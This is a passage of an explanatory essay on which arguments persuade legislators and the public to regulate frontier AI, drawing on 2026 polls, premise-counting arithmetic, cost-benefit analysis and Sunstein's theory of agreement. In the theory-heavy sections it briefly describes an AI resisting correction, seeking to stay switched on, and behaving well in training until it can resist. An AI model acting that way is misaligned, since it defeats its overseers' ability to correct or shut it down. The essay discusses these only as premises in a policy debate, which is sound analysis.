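# Which Arguments Persuade Legislators and the Public to Regulate Frontier AI

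## The arguments, the audiences and what counts as persuasion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose system can write, program, answer questions and work through tasks in many fields, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. Which systems count as frontier changes as companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release stronger ones. Over the past few years, scientists, campaigners and some people inside these companies have asked governments to regulate frontier AI, while others in industry and politics have argued against it. By October 2026, even leaders of frontier companies wanted development to slow so that regulation could catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while President Donald Trump resisted a slowdown because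 he feared that China would gain an advantage.

Regulation of frontier AI can take several forms. A disclosure rule requires a company to publish its safety plans or report its accidents. A testing rule requires it to check a system for dangerous abilities before release, and an audit rule has outsiders check the company's work. Liability makes the company pay for damage its system causes, but lets it decide how careful to be beforehand. Under licensing, nobody may build or release a frontier system without a permit, which the government can refuse. A ban forbids a class of system, either permanently or until its makers meet a condition. Someone can support a disclosure rule and strongly oppose a ban, so we learn little from their support for "regulation" unless we know which kind they mean.

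### Four ways to argue for the same law

A law might require outside experts to test a frontier system before its maker releases it. A supporter could argue for such a law in at least four ways.

> *Prudential*: We don't let a company sell a new drug until someone outside the company has checked it. The same rule should apply to the most powerful AI systems.

> *Theory-heavy*: An AI far more capable than we are would tend to resist correction, whatever goal its training gave it, and a single failure to correct one could permanently end human control of the future. That loss would affect everyone who might ever live, so even a small chance of it justifies outside tests.

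> *Everyday-harm*: Parents are finding out what chatbots tell their children only after the harm is done, and workers are losing jobs to software that nobody independent has examined. Outside tests would catch some of these harms before they reach your home or workplace.

> *From authority*: Leading AI scientists and some AI company heads warn that these systems could escape human control. When the people building them are worried, legislators should require outside tests.

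The prudential argument relies on ordinary caution and on an analogy. Most people accept the caution, so an opponent will usually argue that a chatbot is not like a pill or that delay has drawbacks. The theory-heavy argument depends on a series of claims about how advanced AI would behave and, in this example, on a theory of how much future generations matter. A listener who rejects any one of these claims can reject the conclusion, but one who accepts them all has reason to support much stronger measures than a test.

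Everyday-harm arguments start from things people already see or expect in their own lives. Their weakness is that someone who accepts them need not support regulating frontier AI. A legislator could agree about the harms to children and jobs but respond with a child-safety law or money for retraining, neither of which would require testing frontier systems.

An argument from authority offers the judgement of experts or insiders in place of their reasoning, so the dispute becomes about the speaker's credibility. This can weaken the argument when the audience distrusts the speaker. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The effect of this distrust is unclear, though. People who distrust an executive may discount his warning as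 marketing, or they may find it more believable because it goes against his interest.

Many supporters of regulation hold that arguments with few disputed premises persuade better and remain persuasive when they pass from voters to legislators, from one party to its rival, or from one country to another. They reason that each disputed premise gives some listeners grounds to reject the argument, and that different audiences dispute different premises. But an argument that demands very little of its listeners may also change very little in them. People who already believe that companies should test dangerous products may simply agree when they hear it again, while a stranger and more demanding argument could convince fewer people but turn some of them into activists.

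Comparing the specimens won't settle this, because they differ in subject, emotional force and who seems to be speaking, as well as in the number of premises. If the prudential version beat the theory-heavy one in a test, the cause might be that it has fewer premises, or that people would rather hear about medicines than about the end of human control.

### Seven things that "persuasion" can mean

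When a campaigner reports that a message "works", the next question should be: works at what? The word covers at least seven outcomes.

| Outcome | What has happened | How one could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Someone notices the message | They open the email or watch to the end |
| Belief | They accept a claim about the world | They agree that AI could escape human control |
| Support for a policy | They favour a particular rule | They back mandatory testing in a survey |
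| Salience | They rank the issue high among problems | They name AI when asked what matters most |
| Public commitment | They take a side on the record | They sign a statement or sponsor a bill |
| Vote | They act on the issue when it counts | A legislator votes for the bill; a citizen picks a candidate over it |
| Law | The rule takes effect | The statute still contains the provision |

Different audiences can produce different outcomes on this list. Members of the public can pay attention, change their minds, give AI a higher priority and vote in elections. Legislators can do all of this and also sponsor and pass bills, usually on the advice of staff who read the material first. Officials write the detailed rules and enforce them. Evidence about one audience is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same outcome.

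Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey literature mostly from North America and Europe, stresses that what people think about AI differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. The review also drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and found that the vast majority measure what people think. There is therefore much more evidence on the steps near the top of the table than on those lower down.

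In the Quinnipiac survey, many people who worried that AI could threaten human survival did not choose to halt its development. Of those surveyed, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But when offered four options on the pace of development, only 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. Part of the drop from 86 to 30 percent comes from the format, since a choice among four options splits people who would have said yes to several of them.

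There is a similar gap between opinion and votes. In the midterm elections of November 2026, most voters opposed having a data centre (a warehouse of computers, such as those that run AI systems) in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that this opposition helped Democratic candidates. Most Republicans also opposed local data centres, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

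Inside a legislature, a persuasive argument can fail to produce a law for institutional reasons. A member can easily sign an open letter and never mention the subject again. A committee chair can decline to schedule a bill that most members support. Amendments can remove the clause the campaign was about, a governor or president can veto what remains, and a national law can override a state one (lawyers call this pre-emption). None of these failures would show that the original argument was unconvincing. Nor does a law's passage prove that the argument was good, since the law might have passed for other reasons.

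### How researchers test a message

An ordinary survey measures what people think but can't show what caused their opinions. If people who have read about AI risk favour regulation more than others do, the reading may have persuaded them, or they may have read about it because they were already worried.

A survey experiment gets around this by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and split them at random into two equal groups. One group reads the prudential specimen. The other, the control group, reads nothing or something on an unrelated topic. Then everyone answers the same question. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party, anxiety and everything else, apart from small chance differences. If 71 percent of those who read the specimen favour testing and 66 percent of the control group do, the best estimate is that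 the message raised support by five percentage points.

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about four points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one to nine points. This uncertainty matters especially for the claim about disputed premises, which compares one argument with another rather than with no message. Two decent messages may differ by only a couple of points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference at this level of support, researchers would need roughly 8,500 people in each group. A smaller study that reports "no difference between the arguments" may have had too few participants to detect one.

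Another limit of survey experiments is that respondents are paid to read to the end, nobody argues back, and agreeing has no consequences for them. Field experiments use random assignment in a real setting. For example, researchers might send one version of an email to half of a set of legislative offices and another version to the rest, then count replies or meetings. The recipients are doing their ordinary jobs, so their behaviour is more informative. But researchers can usually observe only a small act early in the process, such as a reply from a staffer, which is far short of a vote.

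### Where American opinion stood in 2026

Americans already have opinions about AI regulation before any message reaches them. The best measure of these opinions for 2026 is a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked largely the same people the same question twice. The centre surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. It asked how much, "overall", they thought the government had done "to regulate artificial intelligence (AI)", and offered the choices "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount". The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results for both waves.

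| Answer | Feb.–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 65% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 26% | 22% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% |
| Not sure | 1% | 1% |

The rise in "too little" was 2.5 points before rounding, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well) from −2.1 to +7.2. Because the interval includes zero, the change is not statistically significant and could be due to chance in who answered. The researchers also compared each person's answers across the two waves for the 1,241 people who took part in both. That gave a rise of 3.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +7.1, which only just includes zero. Opinion between the waves either stayed flat or rose slightly.

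In the same survey, opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49 to 61 percent over the same four months, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reported. The survey could therefore detect a large shift in opinion, which makes the flat result on regulation more informative. Whatever increased opposition to local data centres did not detectably change people's views on regulation.

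Some people who are optimistic about AI also want more regulation. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that in the spring wave, 43 percent of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be "very positive" thought the government had done too little. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans held the same view in both waves.

It is less clear what these people agree on. The question is about AI in general and doesn't mention frontier systems, a specific rule or any trade-off. Respondents thinking of fake videos can give the same answer as those thinking of human extinction, as can those who want a warning label and those who want a ban. In the spring wave, 52 percent of respondents said the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent chose the states, and a third were unsure. Many people seem inclined to support regulation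 without having many details in mind.

Because 68 percent already say "too little", a message can only persuade the remaining third, most of whom think the present amount is about right. An experiment that measured persuasion with this question might therefore find tiny effects for every argument, good or bad.

### Wide agreement, low priority

People can favour more AI regulation and still care more about most other issues. On election day 2026, about 4 in 10 American voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). If each voter gave a single answer, only about 3 in 10 named any other issue, so AI's share was at most that and could be very small. Days earlier, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war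 with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup survey.

Ranking is a harsh measure of salience, because an issue can worry nearly everybody and be nobody's first choice. AI does better when people rate each worry separately. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports a survey of 5,062 adults interviewed between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. Far more were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy (74 percent) and of food and consumer goods (73 percent), about as many were about people being unable to find work (48 percent), and far fewer were about the stock market (21 percent). In the CBS exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

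The term "low salience" therefore needs qualifying. By the autumn of 2026, AI as a whole had become a real worry, and data centres had become an election issue. But a voter who objects to a data centre may be thinking of water, electricity bills or noise, and could be content if the company built it in another state and released its next system untested. The salience of data centres may help a campaign for frontier regulation, but it doesn't show that voters care about frontier regulation itself.

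One plausible reason for the low rank is that people see AI as a danger to others more than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half (48.6 percent) placed AI in the top two risk categories for society, but only 24.1 percent did so for themselves. Personal worry may be growing. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) found that 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before.

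If most people already agree, supporters of regulation often need to raise the issue's priority more than they need to change opinion. For opponents, keeping the priority low may be enough. A good test of an argument would therefore measure whether it prompts people to act as well as whether they agree. A message that raised the share answering "too little" from 68 to 71 percent might have no effect on a legislator's calculations, because hardly anyone would have changed a vote. If a message instead left that share at 68 percent but led one in twenty of those people to phone their representative, the effect could be large. The prudential argument's great merit is that people readily accept it, but it has no obvious advantage in prompting action. Everyday-harm arguments might have one, since they concern people's own lives, and so might theory-heavy arguments, since the stakes they describe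 are the largest.

Public priorities also shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's argument. In January 2026, before the military conflict with Iran, 43 percent of Americans told Pew they were very concerned about petrol and energy prices. By early October, 74 percent said so. A campaign about frontier AI competes for attention with shocks of that size and cannot control when they come. But legislatures also pass many laws that few voters hear about. On such subjects, legislators may listen mainly to staff, colleagues, experts and lobbyists, so an argument that fails to move the public might still persuade them.

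## Counting the premises an argument needs

To judge whether arguments with few disputed premises persuade better, someone must first write the premises down, which people seldom do in speeches and emails. A premise is a claim that an argument takes as a starting point. An argument is valid if accepting all its premises while denying its conclusion would be a contradiction. A consistent listener who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must therefore reject at least one premise, so listing the premises identifies every point where such a listener could disagree.

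Writing out an argument starts with a specific conclusion. "Governments should regulate AI" is too vague, because a disclosure rule and a ban need very different support. The next step is to list what someone would have to believe for the conclusion to follow, with one sentence for each belief. If the conclusion still follows without a sentence, the argument doesn't need it. The last step is to mark the sentences that people in the audience dispute. "Companies are building more capable AI systems" may be a premise, but almost nobody disputes it, so few people will reject the argument because of it.

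### A theory-heavy case

One common argument concludes that governments should stop companies from building AI far more capable than people until someone can show how to control it. The argument has at least five premises that listeners dispute.

| Premise | Why a listener may reject it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is feasible and near | Progress may stall, or may take a century |
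| A very capable system can have any goal | A system that learns from human writing may pick up human values |
| Most goals reward seeking power | A system may want only to finish its task and stop |
| Human control will fail | Developers can test, monitor and switch off their systems |
| The long future matters greatly | We may owe little to people who don't exist yet |

Philosophers call the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis and the claim about power instrumental convergence. The second claim is that systems with different goals would have similar reasons to acquire money and computers and to stay switched on, because these are useful for almost any purpose.

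Some of these premises are stronger than the argument needs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe the danger without claiming that every goal is possible for an AI system. They need only the claim that training can produce a goal the developers didn't intend. In one example, researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still headed as far right as it could. Shulman and Thornley argue that a far more capable system with an unintended goal could learn that letting people switch it off would hinder that goal, and could behave well in training until it was able to resist. The coin game supports the claim about unintended goals, but the claims about concealment and resistance need separate evidence.

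Advocates can likewise weaken the premise "control will fail" to "control could fail". The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 estimates Shulman and Thornley use, put the chance of human-level AI within a century at 50 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives at 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. Someone who accepts these figures thinks people will probably stay in control, but can still want a strong response to a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe. A theory-heavy argument can therefore persuade a listener who has considerable doubts about its premises but doesn't dismiss them.

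The premise about the long future has a different problem: it looks like one claim but contains several. Its best-known form, as Shulman and Thornley set it out, says that the future population will probably be enormous, that those people's lives will be good on the whole, and that a future with more good lives in it is better, other things being equal. Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the third because they think nobody loses anything if those people never exist.

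Whether people accept this premise also depends on how it is presented. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

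### The high-risk-industry case

The best-known prudential argument compares AI with other dangerous engineering. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, writes out the version that she used with UK parliamentarians as an adviser at the campaign group ControlAI. In slightly different words, it runs:

> AI is comparable to other high-risk industries. Companies in those industries must meet strict safety standards. So AI companies should have to meet strict safety standards too.

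García Martínez gives examples from other industries. Engineers must prove that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must complete several phases of testing, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. She says an opponent can reject the argument by saying either that these standards are excessive or that AI isn't similar enough to those industries.

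The argument isn't strictly valid yet, because the premise about other industries describes what the law is, while the conclusion is about what the law should be. A libertarian might agree that drug companies face strict rules but think those rules are a mistake. We can fix this with a stronger premise, that makers of dangerous engineering *ought* to show that it is safe before anyone uses it. Most people would probably still accept that.

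The word "comparable" is harder to repair, because any two things are comparable in some respect. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that a legal analogy requires a settled case and a new case to share some features. It also requires a principle that explains why the law treats the settled case as it does and that covers the new case because of those shared features. Without the principle, the similarities prove nothing. Sunstein's everyday example is a man who assumes that the next German shepherd he meets will be gentle with children because his own is.

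Engineers may have to prove that a bridge is safe because a collapse would kill people who had no say in the risk and no way to inspect the bridge themselves. That principle covers frontier AI if a frontier system could kill people. But we may instead demand proof from engineers because they know how to provide it. They can estimate the heaviest traffic a bridge will carry, while nobody can estimate an equivalent maximum for a system that will attempt whatever millions of users type. On that principle, the comparison either fails or amounts to a demand that no company could meet.

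An opponent can also offer a different analogy, such as ordinary software, which companies usually release first and repair later. Sunstein says that when analogies support different conclusions, someone has to judge which principle is better. The comparison with bridges can start that discussion, but it can't show which principle is better.

### What 70 percent agreement adds up to

Suppose that 70 percent of listeners accept each premise, and that accepting one premise makes a listener no more or less likely to accept another. Then 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) accept both premises of the high-risk-industry argument, and about 17 percent (0.7⁵) accept all five premises of the theory-heavy one.

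Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, we can only say how low or high the shares could go.

| Share of listeners who accept every premise | Two premises | Five premises |
|---|---|---|
| If acceptance is independent | 49% | 17% |
| Lowest possible | 40% | 0% |
| Highest possible | 70% | 70% |

The lowest figures arise when rejections overlap as little as possible. If 30 of 100 listeners reject each premise, two premises draw 60 rejections, so at least 40 listeners accept both. Five premises draw 150 rejections, enough for every listener to reject at least one. The highest figures arise when the same 30 listeners reject every premise. In general, if a share *p* accepts each of *n* premises, the share who accept them all is *pⁿ* if the responses are independent. In any case, it can't exceed *p* or fall below 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative.

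Real audiences probably accept the full arguments at rates above the independent figures, because someone who already worries about AI is likely to accept several premises together. If so, the shorter argument has a smaller advantage, and at the top of the range it has none.

Having fewer premises helps an argument but doesn't guarantee wider acceptance, because one very unpopular premise can lower acceptance more than several mildly doubtful ones. If only 40 percent of listeners accepted each premise of a two-premise argument, 16 percent would accept both, assuming independence. That is slightly fewer than would accept a five-premise argument at 70 percent each. A five-premise argument would need about 87 percent acceptance for each premise to match the 49 percent who would accept a two-premise argument at 70 percent each.

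The number of premises also depends on how the writer divides the argument. Splitting the premise about the long future into its three parts gives the theory-heavy argument seven premises, and 0.7 to the seventh power is 8 percent, even though no listener has changed their mind. This calculation wrongly assumes that 70 percent accept each of the three new claims independently, when the original assumption was that 70 percent accept all three together. Measuring how many people accept the whole set is a better way to compare real arguments than counting premises, which can mislead.

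These calculations about invented listeners show how many people could consistently accept an argument, given how many accept each premise. They don't predict how many people the argument will persuade, which could be higher or lower. People often accept a conclusion for reasons other than those the argument gives. For instance, at least 13 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac survey favoured independent safety standards without being concerned that AI could threaten human survival. People can also accept every premise and still reject the conclusion because they dislike it or distrust the person making the argument.

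### Doing without future generations

Shulman and Thornley try to shorten the theory-heavy argument by removing its most philosophical premise. Longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that governments should prevent catastrophes because extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument has two faults when addressed to democratic governments. Many people reject its premise, and if losing the future is overwhelmingly bad, the argument justifies almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation.

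Their alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule's benefits justify its costs. They propose a ten-year package of US spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume the package would lower the chance of one by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They then calculate the benefit in four steps.

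1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on saving a life is about $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
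4. Agencies count later benefits for less. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion, today.

The $7 million figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save, on average, one life. The argument doesn't depend on counting future generations. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and Shulman and Thornley calculate that those years alone are worth $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

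The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call this a low bar, and ask the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of the coming decade and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They are appealing to plausibility and have no measurement to use instead. The benefit is proportional to this number, so a reader who disagrees can substitute another.

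| Cut in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) | American lives saved on average | Value today | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,150 | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| 0.05 | 90,750 | $323 billion | $0.81 |
| 0.062 | 112,500 | $400 billion | $1.00 |
| 0.1 | 181,500 | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | 907,500 | $3.2 trillion | $8.10 |

The package breaks even if it lowers the risk over a decade by about 0.062 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1, and that their other figures are also too cautious. Using a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, they estimate more than $20 of benefit for each dollar spent. The break-even reduction then falls to about 0.025 points, or 1 in 4,000.

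But the argument still requires the catastrophe to be reasonably likely. Working from Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the risk from all three sources at about 1.85 percent over the decade, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove only about a twentieth of it. A sceptic who puts the whole risk at 0.05 percent can't accept that the package would cut it by 0.1 points, and on the cautious settings would reject the package even if it worked perfectly. Cost-benefit analysis replaces the premise about future people with a much less disputed one about the value of living people, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

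The sum also supports less AI regulation than it seems to. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, nearly $300 billion would go to preventing pandemics and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. On the cautious settings, spending that $10 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe over a decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Even a fairly hard-nosed sceptic might grant that it would. But the money would pay for research and policy design. A testing or licensing law would impose costs on companies and on everyone who has to wait for their products, and the $400 billion doesn't include those costs.

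Even if the package as a whole returns $1.60 per dollar, some items in it may return much less than a dollar and should be dropped. A country with a fifth of America's population would get a fifth of the benefit, about $129 billion, which is far too little to justify buying the package alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost of measures too expensive for any one of them.

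Shulman and Thornley also predict that democratic governments could adopt and keep a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, but would lose most of their voters if they tried strong longtermism. The reasoning is plausible, since agencies already know the method and the policy asks people to pay only for what benefits them. But Shulman and Thornley concede that calls for such spending are unlikely to win much public favour while most people know little about the risks, so the method may reassure budget officials without persuading voters.

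### Agreeing on the rule and not the reason

A campaigner can look for a rule that people with incompatible premises would all support, instead of removing premises from an argument. Suppose three separate arguments for the same rule each convince 30 percent of listeners. If acceptance is independent, 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) reject all three and the other 66 percent accept at least one. Without independence, the share who accept at least one could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. In theory, adding arguments for the same rule can only increase support, unlike adding premises to one argument, which can only reduce it. In practice, a listener who hears a strange argument may start to distrust the ordinary one that came with it, and we would need an experiment to measure how often that happens.

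In what Sunstein (1995) calls an incompletely theorised agreement, people agree on an outcome and a modest explanation for it but leave the deeper question open. They may agree that the law should protect endangered species while one thinks we have duties to nature, another wants stable ecosystems and a third hopes an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree on an abstraction, they "move to a level of greater particularity". The US Sentencing Commission did this when it wrote guidelines for judges. Its seven members couldn't agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and had no detailed evidence on what deters criminals, so they gave up on a theory of punishment and started from the average sentences judges had previously passed.

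Such agreements suit busy people who must keep working together. Sunstein adds that the losing side loses "a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared its deepest beliefs wrong. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can vote for outside testing to protect hospitals from cyberattacks, and a colleague who fears extinction can vote for it too, without either having to persuade the other.

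People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about how to apply it. Sunstein notes that legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety", and have left officials to work out what those terms mean. An AI law requiring "reasonable" precautions might pass in this way, with the argument over what companies must do left until after the vote.

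The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, which he called an overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), Rawls asks how a democracy can stay stable when its citizens hold opposing religious and moral doctrines. He answers that each doctrine may support the same basic principles of justice on its own grounds. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example that Catholics might reach these principles through the natural law tradition and secular humanists by another route. Sunstein says that Rawls looks for shared abstractions among people who may disagree about particular cases, while he himself looks for shared decisions among people who disagree about abstractions. Campaigners for a specific AI rule usually seek the kind of agreement Sunstein describes.

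Still, Rawls gives them a reason to care why their allies agree. He argues that a settlement based only on the parties' interests can't be stable, because it lasts only while circumstances favour it. A coalition for licensing frontier AI might include a trade union that wants to slow job losses, a large AI company that wants fewer competitors and a group that fears extinction. If the company falls behind its rivals, it may decide that licences are a burden and leave, while members who think the rule is right have more reason to stay.

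Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI policy, where some researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased algorithms and others on the dangers of much more advanced systems. They consider such agreements appropriate when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. They name four areas where both groups could support the same policies: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from manipulation. For example, one researcher may support publishing norms out of concern about fraud and abuse now, and another out of concern that someone will openly release a far more powerful system later.

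Their evidence that unity helps is historical. Biologists agreed on shared standards for genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and scientists who opposed missile defence kept to common goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A public quarrel among nanotechnologists in the early 2000s may have reduced that field's influence. These three cases were selected rather than sampled, and they differed in many other ways, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it.

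Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal. The partners may not discover the limits of their agreement until a new question divides them. Settling early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better one. The proposal also adds a premise, that AI policy is urgent, which an opponent can dispute. They consider the worst failure to be an agreement so vague that it commits nobody to anything. Nearly everyone would accept "Developers should ensure responsible AI development," but it would change very little. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be enforceable, which would also give people a reason to dispute it.

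Agreement doesn't make a rule good, either. Sunstein imagines a law against anyone under twenty having a job. Everyone could agree on what it means, but it would be unjust and inefficient. He also recommends modest reasons mainly to judges. He sees no taboo on grand theories in democratic politics and credits them with a part in the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement. Arguments for a margin of safety rarely inspire people to give years of their lives to a cause, as those movements needed them to.

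### What the prudential argument leaves unsaid

"Test dangerous products before release" sounds as though it has hardly any premises. For it to support a law on frontier AI, though, the listener must also believe several things that the slogan leaves out:

- Serious harm is likely enough to be worth guarding against.
- Companies won't prevent it on their own.
- A government rule would reduce it.
- The rule would cost less, in delay and lost benefits, than the harm it prevented.

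Legislators do raise these points. One parliamentarian told García Martínez and her colleagues that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, which would make the rule unnecessary. Others suggested the rule would be useless, asking how anyone could manage something as powerful as AI when governments hadn't even removed videos of suicides from the internet.

These four claims bring the high-risk-industry argument to six premises. If listeners accept each premise independently 70 percent of the time, 12 percent accept all six, compared with 49 percent for the original two. The theory-heavy argument also needs more premises. "Control will fail" already covers the likelihood of harm and companies' failure to prevent it, but a listener must still believe that a government rule would help and that it would do more good than harm. That makes seven premises, which 8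 percent of listeners would accept in full. The high-risk-industry argument therefore needs one fewer premise, and even that difference may disappear, since someone who fears the end of humanity is unlikely to object to the delay a rule would cause.

The prudential argument may still do better if people readily grant the unstated claims. If 90 percent of listeners accept each unstated claim and 70 percent accept each stated one, 32 percent would accept the whole prudential argument and 14 percent the theory-heavy one. The advantage depends on whether people find "regulation works" easier to believe than "most goals reward seeking power", which a survey could test.

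A different objection is that caution can also count against regulation. Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to do much more about catastrophes, accept that very cautious regulation might deprive people of cures for diseases. Others fear that China will take the lead if their own country slows down. A patient waiting for a drug, or a general worried about a rival army, can therefore cite the advice "Don't take a step whose consequences you can't undo" as readily as a safety campaigner can.

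Suppose a testing law delayed by one year a treatment that would have saved 20,000 American lives. By Shulman and Thornley's method, leaving out discounting, the law would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.011 percentage points, or 1 in 9,000, to save as many American lives as the delay would lose. Supporters and opponents may disagree sharply about whether the law could do that, but they would now be arguing about probabilities, which the appeal to ordinary caution allowed them to avoid.

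One of supporters' replies is that the two mistakes differ in kind, because a country that tests too much can relax its rules the next year, while nobody can reverse an extinction. This has some force, although the deaths of patients during the delay are also irreversible. The mistakes differ in the scale of the loss and in whether anyone survives to learn from it, so the reply persuades only people who already think a loss on that scale is possible.

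Another reply is that, in fairness, anyone who imposes a risk on strangers should bear the burden of proving that it is acceptable. We require this of drug companies without first calculating how likely each new drug is to kill. But we do so because earlier drugs have harmed people, and we don't ask publishers to prove that a novel is safe. The reply therefore works only if the listener already thinks AI is more like a drug than a novel.

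García Martínez answers the complaint that regulation doesn't work by arguing that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so past failures are a reason to act sooner. That is a good answer to despair about regulation, but it doesn't show that an early rule would be competently made.

The strongest defence of the prudential argument is that its unstated premises become easier to accept as the demand gets smaller. A rule that companies must publish the results of tests they already run delays almost nothing, so it can be worth having even if disaster is very unlikely. Justifying outside testing before release takes somewhat more confidence that the danger is real and that the tests can find it. Justifying a ban takes a great deal more confidence. Many people who accept the case for publishing test results could therefore reject a ban without inconsistency, and a campaigner for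 the ban will need further premises to persuade them.

Those further premises tend to come from theory. Sunstein observes that lawyers who reason by analogy are sometimes pushed towards general theories, because their modest explanations don't make clear enough which similarities matter. If a hostile witness asks a legislator how a chatbot is like a bridge, "both could be dangerous" won't be enough for long, and a fuller answer may be that a very capable system could escape its makers' control. The prudential argument would then have the same disputed premises as its rival. How often that happens probably depends on the setting. Poll respondents don't have to defend the analogy, but legislators may face people hired to challenge it by a company whose product is at stake.

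## Which AI risks the public finds most compelling

Campaigners for regulating frontier AI usually name a danger, and they have several to choose from. They could open a speech in favour of outside testing with lost jobs, a chatbot that harmed a teenager, a terrorist with a home-made virus, or the end of humanity. Counting how many people believe in each danger gives little help with this choice, because people can believe in a danger without caring much about it.

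*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) sought to learn which messages about the dangers of AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

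Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks. The paper recommends campaigning on jobs and children, a strategy that its test supports.

### Turning choices into a ranking

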